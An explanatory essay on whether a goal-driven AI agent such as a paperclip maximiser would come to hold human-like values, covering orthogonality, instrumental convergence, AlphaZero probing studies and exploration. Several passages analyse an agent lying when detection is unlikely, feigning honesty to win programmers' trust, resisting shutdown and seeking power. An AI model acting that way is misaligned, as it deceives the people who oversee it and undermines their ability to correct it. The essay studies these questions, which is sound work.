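# Would a capable AI agent come to have human-like values just by pursuing its goals?

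## What would it mean for an AI to have human-like values?

An AI agent is a computer system that chooses actions to achieve a goal. People who study the risks of advanced AI have long disagreed about whether a capable enough agent would come to care about the things people care about, whatever goal it began with. Their usual example is the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI whose only goal is for as many paperclips as possible to exist. According to *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, a wiki entry on the discussion site LessWrong, the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky first described it on a mailing list. Paperclips suited the example because nobody is likely to build such a machine and nobody has strong feelings about paperclips, as they might about curing cancer.

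Suppose the agent is very good at making paperclips. It surveys unfamiliar ground for ore and experiments on alloys that have no use yet. It signs contracts with mining firms and keeps them even when it gets a better offer. It predicts, better than most people could, what will offend a negotiator and how much smoke a town will tolerate. Someone who watched it for a year might call it curious, fair and perceptive, and might conclude that it had acquired a good part of human morality. Someone else might answer that its only goal is still to make paperclips. They agree about everything the agent has done, but disagree about why it did those things and what it would do if circumstances changed.

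### Wanting something for itself and wanting it as a means

A *final value* (or final goal) is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an *instrumental value* is something it wants only because it helps bring about something else. One way to tell them apart is to keep asking why something is good. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002), helping people in need is good because it meets their needs, and meeting their needs is good perhaps because it pleases them. Eventually the only answer left is that something "just is" good, and that thing is a final value.

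Yudkowsky (2007), in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, gives the distinction a formal version. An idealised decision-maker has a list of possible actions and a list of possible outcomes. A utility function $U$ assigns each outcome a number, and a probability function $P$ gives the chance of each outcome $o$ if the decision-maker takes action $a$. It then takes the action with the highest expected utility:

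$$EU(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

Yudkowsky's example is a person whose sister has pneumonia. $U$ is 1 if she lives and 0 if she dies. She lives with probability 0.9 if she gets penicillin and 0.3 if she does not, so the two actions have expected utilities of 0.9 and 0.3, and the person gives her the penicillin. But penicillin appears nowhere in $U$. All its value comes through $P$, that is, through beliefs about what penicillin does. If the person came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, the wish to administer it would vanish and $U$ would stay exactly as it was. (Human motivation is a good deal messier than this, as Yudkowsky grants, and an AI need not contain anything that looks like a tidy utility function. The model is useful because it makes the distinction sharp.)

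It follows that an agent can do something reliably and well without placing final value on it. People who want to drive somewhere open the car door every time, but they don't value opening it for its own sake. It also follows that a final value need not override everything else. Someone who would let the sister die if saving her destroyed the Earth still values her life for itself, but other things in $U$ weigh more.

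Here, "wanting" refers to how a system selects its actions and does not imply that it has feelings. Yudkowsky writes "terminal" for "final", and many philosophers write "intrinsic". The philosopher Christine Korsgaard objected that "intrinsic" properly describes value that a thing has because of its own properties, while people can want something for its own sake because of its history. A commonly proposed example is the pen Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. People can also want something both for its own sake and as a means to something else. Knowledge is useful, for example, but many people would want it even if it were not.

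### Why human values look like many things

In *Ethics*, the philosopher William Frankena collected the things that writers on the subject have considered possible goods in themselves. His eighteen-line list includes life and consciousness, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship and cooperation, the just distribution of goods, freedom, and "adventure and novelty". The paperclip agent appeared to pursue several of these. Frankena offered the items as candidates and noted that they overlap and that others could be added.

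*Complexity of value* is the thesis that people want many things for their own sake, and that no short rule captures them all. Yudkowsky's *Complexity of value* uses Frankena's list to motivate it. One might object that the things on the list reduce to a single value, since perhaps people want freedom only because it makes them happy. Yudkowsky replies by considering other ways to produce the happiness. An agent that cared only about happiness might well promote freedom if it could change the world only slightly. A powerful one could produce more happiness in other ways, such as by creating a vast number of brains set to maximum happiness, with no freedom anywhere. Anyone who recoils from that outcome wants freedom for more than the happiness it brings. G. E. Moore had earlier used a similar argument against the view that pleasure is the only good. That view implies that a world containing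 only pleasure would be better than one with slightly less pleasure but also knowledge, love and beauty, which Moore found absurd.

Both arguments depend on how the reader reacts to an imagined world, and a determined hedonist can accept that world. Henry Sidgwick reviewed the proposed goods and concluded that only their pleasantness made any of them good. Frankena himself kept every item, provided that what counts as good is the *experience* of it. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can establish the thesis definitively without first settling what goodness is. But Sidgwick was asking what is good, whereas complexity of value, as defined here, is about what people want, which is what matters for a question about human-like values. Sidgwick could be right about goodness while people went on wanting freedom and truth even when that meant less pleasure.

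Each human value also contains a lot of detail. Yudkowsky imagines a programmer trying to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI first proposes a universe full of tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After more explanation it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a person living in a simulation. Each time, the programmer discovers another preference that the earlier explanations left out, such as wanting one's friends to be real people. Yudkowsky also makes a separate and stronger claim, the fragility of value, which is that a specification with a small part missing may lose nearly all of the worth rather than a small part of it. His example is an AI that understands everything about a good life except that somebody conscious has to be living it.

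A simple starting point could still lead to complex values, because a short process can produce a result that no short rule describes. Yudkowsky allows that a small program with an enormous amount of computing power might in principle find human-like values by re-running evolution until a species similar to humanity appeared. But the complexity of value makes it very unlikely that an agent would arrive at human values by luck. For the paperclip agent to end up with them, something about its situation has to supply the items on the list in roughly the right detail.

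### What the orthogonality thesis leaves open

Most of the later discussion centers on two theses that the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). One is the *orthogonality thesis*, which says that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go together with "more or less any final goal". Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means, and this doesn't require the ends to be sensible. An extremely intelligent agent could therefore have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on Boracay, or of calculating digits of pi. Bostrom allows some exceptions in extreme cases. A very simple system might lack the memory for very complicated goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

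The *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that some values are useful as means to a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's examples are preserving oneself, keeping one's final goals unchanged, improving one's own thinking, developing better technology, and acquiring resources. Critics have questioned how far this convergence extends, but if it holds even roughly, it explains much of the paperclip agent's behavior. An agent that will need facts it doesn't yet have has reason to look for them, and this looks like curiosity from the outside.

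Together, the theses allow an agent to share many human pursuits but no human final values. Bostrom uses survival as an example. Humans seem to place some final value on staying alive, but an artificial agent might place none on it and still protect itself, because it can do more to achieve its goal if it survives.

Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, separates a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. The argument for both begins with aliens who offer a fortune for every paperclip. A person who took up the offer would have no special trouble working out how many paperclips a plan would produce, or which plan would produce more, because these are ordinary factual questions. A system that answered them and then acted on the plan with the highest count would pursue paperclips without being paid. The weak form is that, since the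 goal is tractable, such an agent exists *somewhere* in the space of possible designs. The strong form is that the agent need not be twisted, inefficient or blind to its own workings, and that pursuing paperclips would be no harder for it than the problem of making them already is. The strong form is more contestable, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano has given some weight to the possibility that only certain goals remain stable in powerful agents.

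The weak form is only about what is possible, and many possible things never happen. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes the usual arguments for aiming to show only that almost no pairing of intelligence and motivation is contradictory or physically impossible. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both acknowledge this limit. Bostrom notes that a logically possible combination may not be easy to build in practice, and Yudkowsky notes that particular designs may accommodate some goals and not others.

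It therefore matters a lot which claim about human-like values is being made. If the claim is that *every* sufficiently capable agent must acquire them, weak orthogonality refutes it, because a single possible paperclip maximiser is a counterexample. If the claim is that *most* capable agents would acquire them, or that the ones people actually train would, weak orthogonality does not refute it. Strong orthogonality does not settle the matter either, because it concerns how hard it is for an agent to pursue a given goal, not how often training produces agents with that goal. According to LessWrong's entry, human values "seem unlikely to spontaneously emerge in a generic optimization process". That may well be right, but it is a claim about likelihood and needs its own evidence.

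### Four steps from knowing to caring

An agent can stand in at least four relations to something that humans value.

1. It *represents* the value. It holds information that predicts what people would judge good or bad, whether or not that information moves it.
2. It *serves* the value as a means to something else.
3. It *wants the value for itself*.
4. It wants the value *in the human form*, with roughly the scope and weight that people give it.

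The steps are ordered by how closely they resemble what people have, but an agent can skip some. A designer might build in honesty as a final value for an agent that never had any other use for it. But most arguments that human-like values would emerge on their own start near the lowest step and work upwards, and honesty is a convenient example of where those arguments need more support.

An AI could have human-like values in the sense that it represents them. The paperclip agent buys steel from people, so its world model (what it uses to predict events, including the effects of its own actions) needs to include them. It learns which statements a supplier would call a lie, which half-truths the supplier would forgive, and how long a grudge lasts. In Yudkowsky's description, a paperclip maximiser could predict very accurately what humans will say and think about right and wrong while choosing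 its actions purely by the number of paperclips. A swindler needs to know as much about honesty as an honest trader does, and probably more. An argument that capable agents must understand honesty therefore doesn't show whether they will tell the truth.

The steel suppliers of a paperclip-making agent may have good reason to trust it. Bostrom points out that an agent can miss out on profitable deals if its partners do not trust it to keep its side. As a made-up example, suppose a lie would gain the agent 100 paperclips, but being discovered would lose it 10,000 in future business. If the chance of discovery is $p$, the expected gain from lying is $100 - 10{,}000p$ paperclips, so the agent tells the truth whenever $p$ is above 1%. With repeated dealings and careful auditors, it could be truthful nearly all the time. But at $p = 0.1\%$ the expected gain is 90 paperclips, and the agent lies.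 Bostrom makes the same point on a larger scale with an agent that cooperates with humanity because cooperation yields more digits of pi. It would stop at once if it found that destroying humanity would yield more. Years of honest dealing with the steel suppliers would not show what the agent would do in that case, because honesty served its goal throughout.

For the agent to want honesty for its own sake, $U$ has to change. Suppose $U$ now subtracts $h$ for every lie, discovered or not. The lie is then worth $100 - 10{,}000p - h$, so if $h$ is 500, the agent tells the truth even when nobody could find out. Bostrom describes one way that usefulness might lead an agent to make such a change. To be credible, the agent might adopt honouring its earlier commitments as a final goal and let others verify that it had done so. This argument explains how an agent could go from finding a value useful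 to wanting it for its own sake, but it assumes that the agent can rewrite its own goals and that its partners can inspect them. If the partners see only its behaviour, appearing honest earns the same deals, and the agent's best policy may be the one Yudkowsky describes as "say what makes the programmers trust you".

Suppose the agent has made the change and now values, as an end in itself, keeping its commitments to parties who were in a position to check. Human honesty covers much more than that. People object to misleading silences as well as false statements, even when the victim is a child or a stranger with nothing to trade. They also make exceptions. Most would forgive a kind lie about a bad haircut, and most would think it right to lie to a murderer about where the victim is hiding. The weight $h$ that the agent gives to honesty matters as much as the scope. With $h$ at 50, the agent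 values honesty as an end in itself but still tells the 90-paperclip lie. With $h$ large enough to outweigh everything else, it tells the murderer the truth. And if its goal were to minimize the number of lies in the world, it might do best by killing everyone who could tell one. People disagree about some of these cases, so human honesty covers a range, but all three of these agents fall outside it.

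## Can one simple goal give rise to many detailed values?

The paperclip agent's goal fits in one line, but to act on it the agent has to compare situations that contain no new paperclips yet. It has to decide whether a full warehouse in a hostile town is better than an empty one in a friendly town. The obvious way to compare them is by how many paperclips it can expect to end up with from each, if it chooses well from then on. If $U$ is the final goal and $\pi$ stands for any plan the agent could follow from situation $s$, then the value of the situation is

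$$V(s) = \max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}\,[\,U \mid s, \pi\,]$$

Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses this idea. It represents an agent's future as a tree that branches at choices and chance events. The agent's utility function, $U$, scores only the endings, but every point in the tree has a value, $V$, which is the best expected utility the agent can still reach from there. A single goal therefore gives rise to a huge number of detailed values, all of them instrumental. The important questions here are how stable those values are and how many of them resemble what people want.

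### What a trusted supplier is worth

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the agent will make 100 paperclips if a load of steel arrives on time and none otherwise. A supplier with whom it has built up trust delivers on time with probability 0.9, while strangers on the open market do so with probability 0.5. The agent expects 90 paperclips with the supplier and 50 with a stranger, so the supplier is worth 40 paperclips to it.

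The same subtraction gives the value of anything that affects the delivery. If a broken truck would lower the probability to 0.7, a working truck is worth 20 paperclips. If a rude email would lower it by 0.03, courtesy is worth 3 paperclips. Nobody gave the agent a goal about trucks or manners, but it values both because they affect the delivery. It would have as many of these detailed values as there are facts that affect whether the steel arrives.

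These prices can't simply be added up. Losing the truck costs 20 and losing the supplier costs 40, but losing both costs only 40, because the truck was useful only for the supplier's deliveries. Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences* makes the general point that a sum of instrumental values may count the same value twice, whereas a final value, once achieved, still counts whatever happens later.

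Now the agent installs a machine that makes steel on site and never fails. It expects to make 100 paperclips with or without the supplier, so the supplier is worth nothing to it, and neither are the truck and the courtesy. If the machine breaks down 5% of the time, the supplier is worth 2 paperclips as a backup. The supplier is as reliable and pleasant as before, but is worth less because the agent has another source of steel.

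Yudkowsky notes in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* that an agent able to calculate every consequence directly would not need separate instrumental values. These values are shortcuts. If $B$ tends to lead to $C$ regardless of how the agent got $B$, aiming for $B$ saves effort, but the agent should drop the shortcut wherever $B$ doesn't lead to $C$.

### What AlphaZero learned from winning and losing

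No chess player can calculate from the opening to the end of the game, so players need shortcuts. This makes chess a good setting for studying how shortcuts form, and AlphaZero, which DeepMind described in 2018, is still one of the clearest examples. It learned by *reinforcement learning*, training in which behaviour that earns a numerical reward becomes more likely. It played against itself and saw no human games. Its reward depended only on the result, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

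For each position, AlphaZero's neural network outputs a probability for each possible move and a number $v$ between −1 and 1 that estimates the expected result. A *value function* $V(s)$ is a learned estimate of how much future reward a situation $s$ leads to, and $v$ is the value function of an agent whose only goal is to win at chess. Training reduced the squared difference $(z - v)^2$ between the estimate and the actual result $z$, and a search procedure used the network to evaluate positions several moves ahead.

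In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) tested what the network had learned. They took positions from 100,000 human games and scored each one on many human concepts. Some scores came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine with hand-written measures of features like king safety and mobility. The team wrote another 116 measures themselves, for features such as forks and pins. For each concept, they fitted a linear formula, called a probe, to predict the score from the activity of a single layer of the network, with a penalty for using too many of the layer's 16,384 numbers. They measured success by $r^2$, which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a formula that always guesses the average.

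For Stockfish's overall score for a position, $r^2$ rose above 0.75 by the tenth of the network's twenty layers. It was very low early in training, started to climb after about 16,000 of the million training steps, and levelled off around 128,000. Many other concepts followed a similar course. The team also checked which concepts best predicted the network's own estimate $v$. At first, the best predictor was mostly *material*, meaning who has more pieces. King safety and mobility became important only later. The concepts developed in much the same way in a second training run.

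A probe can show that information is present in a layer without showing that the network uses it, and McGrath and colleagues warn that their probes may have picked up something that is only correlated with the human concept. The probes could barely recover some concepts, especially ones about pawns. In twelve of the positions where one probe's score differed most from Stockfish's, the probe's score was too favourable to White, and in all twelve White could take Black's queen. Stockfish searches deeper during an exchange of pieces, so its scoring formula can ignore imminent captures, but AlphaZero's search stops at a fixed depth, so its network has to account for them. So what an agent needs to track depends on how it works as well as on the world.

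Piece values give a simpler comparison. Beginners learn that a knight or bishop is worth about three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine. Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, had AlphaZero play 10,000 fast games against itself and fitted a formula that predicted the result from piece counts alone:

$$g(s) = \tanh(w^{\top} d)$$

Here $d$ lists how many more pawns, knights and so on one side has than the other, along with a constant, and $w$ holds the weights. Dividing the weights by the pawn's weight gives each piece's value in pawns. They then retrained AlphaZero from scratch under altered rules and calculated the piece values again in the same way.

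| Rules | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook values, ordinary chess | 3 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| AlphaZero, ordinary chess | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 |
| AlphaZero, stalemate counts as a win | 2.95 | 3.13 | 4.76 | 8.96 |
| AlphaZero, pawns may always advance two squares | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| AlphaZero, pawns may also move sideways | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

Under the ordinary rules of chess, AlphaZero's games yield nearly the same piece values that human players had settled on long before. When pawns can move sideways, they become much more useful, and a queen is worth fewer than six of them. The goal is still to win, but how much each piece helps has changed. Counting stalemate as a win changes the goal itself slightly, and it shifts the piece values less than sideways pawn moves do.

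One chess variant lets players capture their own pieces. About 1% of AlphaZero's self-captures removed its own queen, the most valuable piece after the king. Tomašev and colleagues report that most of these captures were unnecessary and came in positions AlphaZero was already winning, and that nothing in its training rewarded a quick win. AlphaZero gave up its queen when the piece no longer affected the result, which a human player would probably hesitate to do.

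AlphaZero's games also contain features absent from human games, according to *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). The researchers extracted new concepts from the network without specifying in advance what to look for, using earlier stages of its training to pick out complex positions. They then had four of the world's top grandmasters study examples to see whether people could understand and apply the concepts. So pursuing a simple goal can lead the same network to learn both human concepts and concepts unfamiliar to people.

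The overlap between what AlphaZero and human players value is limited evidence that a paperclip agent would come to have human-like values. AlphaZero and human players have the same goal in the game and face the same rules, so it isn't surprising that they value the same means. The paperclip agent has a different goal from people, and it need not face many of their constraints, such as bodies that tire and children who need years of care.

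### When a better means comes along

The supplier lost its value, just as freedom would for the powerful happiness maximiser in the previous section. In *Complexity of value*, Yudkowsky turns the freedom example into a general test: when someone claims that an agent would want $A$ because $A$ leads to $B$, one should look for some $C$ that leads to $B$ even better.

The formula for $V$ shows why greater capability makes any given means easier to replace. A thing's worth to an agent is the best the agent can do with it minus the best the agent can do without it. New abilities often improve what the agent can do without it, as the steel machine did. This weakens the hope that an agent would become more human-like as it became more capable, at least by this route, because human-like means are often good means for agents with roughly human limitations.

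Capability can also create new instrumental values. Ore on the seabed is worth nothing to an agent that cannot dive and a lot to one that can. A very capable paperclip agent might therefore place value on more things than a weak one does. But there is no particular reason for the new items to be ones that people care about, and the old ones remain only for as long as they are useful. (A learning system may be slow to update its estimates, and whether a means can outlive its usefulness and become an end is a separate question, which comes later.)

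### How much do different goals have in common?

Perhaps nearly every goal requires the same few means. If so, we could predict what a capable agent would value without knowing its goal. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, that it is hard to predict what a superintelligence would want as an end, but easier to predict some of what it would want as a means. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is the best-known version of this idea, and three philosophers have recently tried to determine how much of it is correct.

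In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow starts by distinguishing two claims that people tend to confuse, that something would be useful to *have* and that it would be rational to *pursue*. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many aims, but trying to become one is a bad idea because it would take so much time and likely fail. The same distinction applies to the more pleasant instrumental values. If winning the supplier's trust meant making 50 fewer paperclips, the agent would not pursue it, even though having the trust would be worth 40.

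Gallow then imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, with randomly chosen desires. In the simplest version, every complete way the world could go gets a utility drawn independently from the same bell curve, and Sia maximises expected utility. In a one-off choice between two options, she is equally likely to prefer either one, whatever they are. When she has more than two options, or makes a sequence of choices, three biases appear.

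- *Leaving less to chance.* An option that leads to one world for certain gets that world's number in full, however high or low. A gamble averages several numbers and tends to land in the middle. The spread of an option's expected utility is proportional to $\sqrt{\sum_W P(W)^2}$, which is 1 for a certainty and about 0.71 for an even gamble between two worlds. The option with the wider spread is more likely to come out best of several, and also more likely to come out worst.
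- *Keeping her desires.* Suppose that with new desires Sia would choose prize $a$, while with her present ones she can choose whichever of $a$ and $b$ she likes better. Keeping her desires gives her the better of two random draws and changing them gives her one, so under this model she keeps them two times in three.
- *Having more choices later.* If Sia can take today's prize or wait for nine others, one on each following day, only one random Sia in ten will like today's best. The other nine wait.

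He finds no general bias towards survival, resources, better technology or self-improvement. The bias towards having more choices later can even work against survival. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette, and she faces the same choice again after each round she survives. Playing leads to more possible choices, so a random Sia who commits to a plan at the start is much more likely to play than to take the safe option. And if Sia only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would delay her.

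Gallow's conclusions depend heavily on how he draws Sia's desires at random. He lets her care about every detail of how things go, including the route she took, and how she values one detail has no connection to how she values the next. Almost none of the desires drawn this way resemble "make paperclips", where almost nothing matters except the number of paperclips. Gallow argues that real agents act in the full, detailed world, and that it would beg the question to assume Sia doesn't mind interrupting her calculations of pi to seize resources. That is fair if the question is what follows from rationality alone. It is less relevant to agents that people actually train, whose goals probably have more structure than a random draw, and Gallow ends by calling for empirical work on what those goals will be.

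Tarsney's conclusion is more favourable to Bostrom. He too considers an agent with random final goals, and he defines it as having more power when it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. If situation $A$ allows everything that $B$ allows and something more, the agent is more likely to choose $A$. If $A$ extends the range in every direction, the agent chooses it with probability 1, and will even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get there. With some idealisation, survival fits this pattern, because a living agent can choose not to act and so get whatever would have happened if it had died. Free information also fits, because an agent can always ignore what it learns, while money and energy fit more loosely.

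The two sets of results differ largely over what counts as an outcome, so they are less opposed than they look. If outcomes include the route that the agent took, as they do for Gallow, two different choices never lead to the same outcome. Neither choice's range of outcomes can then contain the other's, so Tarsney's stronger results do not apply. His weaker comparison still works, because it only requires one range to contain a relabelled copy of the other, but it shows only that a random agent is *at least as* likely to choose the larger range.

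Tarsney also concedes that most real choices involve trade-offs. A paperclip agent that builds its factory on the coast gains access to shipping but loses access to the mines in the hills. Each site allows things that the other doesn't, so the theorems can't be used to predict which one the agent will choose. He thinks they become more predictive for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power. This makes sense, because such power would give the agent almost every option that any alternative would.

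Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes what would help an agent from what it will do. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. Anyone who concludes that AI agents will disempower humanity has to show that they will pursue power to a catastrophic degree, and Thorstad argues that the usual arguments fall well short of showing this.

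Thorstad's main target is a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. According to the theorem, however rewards are assigned to the states an agent can reach, at least as many of the possible reshufflings of those rewards favour moving to a region with more options as favour the reverse. Shutdown is a single state with no way out, so most goals seem to favour avoiding it. Thorstad responds by adding "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which an agent can enter but never leave. By the same method of counting, most goals favour going to Dreamland and staying there. If agents would do this, they are easy to divert. If a sensible agent would instead see that all the sheep-counting states are much alike, then the number of states is a poor guide to its behaviour, including in the argument about shutdown.

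Thorstad's restraint comes from having several final values. The paperclip agent has only one, so it has no equivalent of his scruples about the bank, and only the risk and the resources required hold it back. Weak convergence undermines both the prediction that almost any capable agent will seize power and the hope that almost any capable agent will come to share a rich set of human pursuits.

### Which human values are on the list?

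Even if all of Bostrom's list were correct, it would cover only part of Frankena's. Survival matches "life", and gathering information matches "knowledge". Resources and open options are related to power, security and freedom. Trade gives an agent some use for cooperation and a good reputation, and exploration may do the same for novelty, as discussed in the next section. But nothing on Bostrom's list corresponds to love, beauty or aesthetic experience, or requires a just distribution of goods beyond what keeps trading partners willing to deal.

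The paperclip agent could still come to value some of these locally, as it did courtesy. If jokes made the supplier more patient about late payments, the agent would learn what the supplier finds funny, in as much detail as the work required, and would value the jokes for the extra paperclips they led to. But another agent, with a different goal and no supplier, would have no reason to learn them. Detailed instrumental values depend on a particular goal and setting, while those that many goals might share are few and general. To show that any capable agent would acquire human-like values, one would have to find values that are both detailed and widely shared. The chess players had such values only because they had the same goal and the same rules.

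Instrumental goals lead to restraint that looks like consideration for others, and this restraint follows from the agent's plan without anyone having to add it. An agent that wants ore in order to make paperclips takes care not to damage the railway because it will need it again, whereas an agent that wanted ore for its own sake could wreck the railway to get it. If the agent doesn't know which tasks will come next, it has reason to look after anything of general use. If several copies of it work on different parts of the plan, each has reason to behave predictably and leave tools where the others can find them.

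However, the agent protects only what serves its plan. It spares the railway because it carries steel, but has no such reason to spare a village that contributes nothing to paperclips. One proposal for getting around this is to build an agent with no final goal, only goals of the restrained, instrumental kind. People's projects mostly depend on the same general-purpose means, so an agent that avoided interfering with those would mostly avoid interfering with people. Nobody has yet worked out exactly what such a goal would look like, and the idea depends on convergence being strong enough for a few shared means to stand in for most of what people are trying to do. The proposal is also about how to build a new agent, and an agent that already has a final goal has no evident reason to give it up.

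## Would any capable agent become curious or bored?

Curiosity is one of the better candidates for a value that is both detailed and widely shared. An agent that makes paperclips and an agent that cures diseases both start out ignorant of facts that matter to their goals, and both do worse if they never discover them. Boredom looks like another candidate. People who find a task boring look for another one, and an agent that never did this might keep using a poor method forever and never try a better one.

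### The case for a universal boredom

Yudkowsky (2009), in *In Praise of Boredom*, argued that not every intelligent agent would share the human distaste for repetition. A commenter on the essay disagreed and called boredom "a universal instrumental value". Agents often fail by getting stuck. Doing science or building spaceships requires searching through a vast number of possibilities, and an agent that keeps sampling the same spot searches badly. An efficient searcher will therefore tend to leave places it has already searched. That is most of what boredom makes people do, so if this argument is right, nobody would need to program boredom into a machine.

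This view also explains why some things rarely bore anyone. People do not tire of food for long, and a gold-mining agent would not tire of digging as long as it kept finding gold, though it would tire of research that led nowhere. Boredom would signal that the local opportunities have run out, and human boredom would be a rough version of that signal in an animal with a limited brain.

Yudkowsky agrees that every agent has to divide its effort between *exploiting* the best option it has found and *exploring* others that might be better. But he denies that an efficient division would look like human boredom. People want a steady supply of new things at a middle level of detail. They don't need variety in their breathing or in the laws of physics, and they don't get bored with thinking as such. But they would hate to play the same level of Super Mario Brothers forever, even if a few pixels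 changed colour each time. An activity counts as new here only if it teaches them something. Evolution may have given people this taste because it made their ancestors explore, but Yudkowsky thinks people now want novelty for its own sake.

The two sides therefore disagree about how much exploration an ordinary goal would pay for. In a simple case, one can calculate it.

### How much exploring is worth the cost

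Suppose an agent has a method that yields a reward of 0.6 per round. Another method, which it has never tried, yields a fixed reward per round that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A single trial reveals that reward. The untried method yields 0.5 on average, so the agent loses an average of 0.1 in the trial round. But afterwards it can keep the new method if it is better and go back to the old one if it is worse. The new method has a 0.4 probability of being better, in which case it yields 0.2 more on average, so the trial gains the agent an average of 0.08 in each later round. The expected gain exceeds the expected loss whenever at least two rounds follow the trial.

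In general, if the known method pays $k$ (at least 0.5) and $n$ rounds will follow the trial, exploring pays when

$$n\,\frac{(1-k)^2}{2} \;>\; k - \frac{1}{2}$$

The left side is the *value of information*, which is how much better the agent expects to do by choosing with the information than without it. The right side is what the agent gives up to get the information. *Theory of Choice in Bandit, Information Sampling and Foraging Tasks* describes the same pattern in a wider class of problems: sampling is worth more when the agent is more uncertain and has longer to use what it learns, and each sample reduces the uncertainty that made sampling worthwhile.

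If the known method instead yields 0.95, trying the new one loses 0.45 on average. The new method is better only one time in twenty, and then by an average of 0.025, so the expected gain is 0.00125 per later round. The trial is worthwhile only if more than 360 rounds follow it. An agent with 300 rounds left is therefore right to skip the trial, and it will never learn what the new method yields.

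With an unlimited supply of untried methods, all with the same odds, the agent keeps trying new ones until it finds one that is good enough. If it has 1,000 rounds ahead of it, good enough means about 0.97, which takes about 33 trials on average. If it has a million rounds, the threshold rises to about 0.999, which takes about 1,000 trials. An agent with a longer future explores more in total but spends a smaller share of its time exploring, about 0.1% instead of 3%. Once the agent stops exploring, it has no reason to start again, because the method it has found works as well as ever and fewer rounds remain in which to use a better one.

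The calculation above helps answer one of the commenter's objections. Yudkowsky had predicted that a paperclip maximiser would put a lot of effort into finding efficient methods at first, then less as the improvements got smaller, and would end up repeating the best known method. The commenter replied that this agent stops exploring only because Yudkowsky chose an example in which the search space runs out. But the agent in the calculation stops even though its search space never runs out, because the improvement it can still expect isn't worth the effort of looking.

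The calculation assumes that payoffs have a ceiling and stay fixed. If there is no ceiling, and a few rare methods are enormously better than the rest, the search can take up a large share of the agent's time. If payoffs change, the agent's knowledge becomes outdated and it has to keep checking. A paperclip agent that sells into a changing market would keep exploring as long as the market kept changing. But a ton of steel can make only so many paperclips, and an agent with enough control over its surroundings could prevent many of the changes that would otherwise force it to explore again.

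### Curiosity without the delight

Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar case about curiosity in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website. They argue that an agent that takes no delight in discovery could still investigate, by estimating what a piece of information is worth and getting it whenever that exceeds the resources required. This is their reply to the argument that a superintelligence lacking curiosity would have to give itself some, since it would otherwise miss facts it needed. They say that argument poses a false dilemma between delighting in discovery and never investigating anything.

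The difficult case for this reply is information whose use nobody can foresee. A curious person notices an odd patch of dirt, digs for no particular reason, and finds treasure. Nothing about the patch suggested a benefit, so an agent that calculates benefits would seem to have no reason to dig. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an agent can learn from experience how often such digging turns up something useful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one odd patch in 200 hides ore worth 1,000 paperclips. Digging under an odd patch then yields 5 paperclips on average, so the agent should dig whenever that would use up resources worth less than 5 paperclips. It can also poke at its surroundings, follow up small anomalies and set aside time for apparently useless topics, as a policy that it expects to produce more paperclips overall.

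Human curiosity is not an especially good guide to what is worth knowing. People were long satisfied with the explanation that an angry Thor caused lightning, and students today often find the mathematics of lightning dull even though it is far more useful. An agent that already investigates whatever is worth investigating would not achieve its goal any better by starting to enjoy the investigation. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a chess grandmaster who tries to become attached to pawns. The grandmaster already protects pawns when that helps to win, so the attachment would only get in the way when protecting them doesn't help.

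All this assumes that the agent can estimate the value of information reasonably well. Exact solutions exist only for a narrow range of problems, so real agents need shortcuts. Engineers have often given learning systems extra reward for reaching new or surprising situations. If this kind of shortcut were the only practical way to get an agent to explore, capable agents might all need something close to a curiosity drive.

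Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, tested whether a system could learn to explore without any such bonus. They fine-tuned a small language model to choose among three slot machines, each with its own fixed chance of paying out, and trained it only to maximise reward. After each round, there was a set chance that new machines would replace the old ones. On their scale, choosing at random scores 0 and always knowing the best machine scores 1. When the same machines stayed for 30 rounds on average, the agent scored 0.70, better than the 0.61 of Thompson sampling, a standard method that picks each option about as often as that option is likely to be the best. When the machines changed every round, the agent scored 0.04, about the same as choosing at random. Its score also fell to that level when the researchers limited its memory to very recent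 history. In a small maze with holes and a goal, the trained agent wandered widely at first and later mostly took routes to the nearest goal.

So reward alone can produce exploration, given a memory and a world that stays the same long enough for knowledge to be useful. But the agent began as a language model that had already learned from a great deal of text, and it trained on records of random actions, so it never had to seek out varied experience itself during training.

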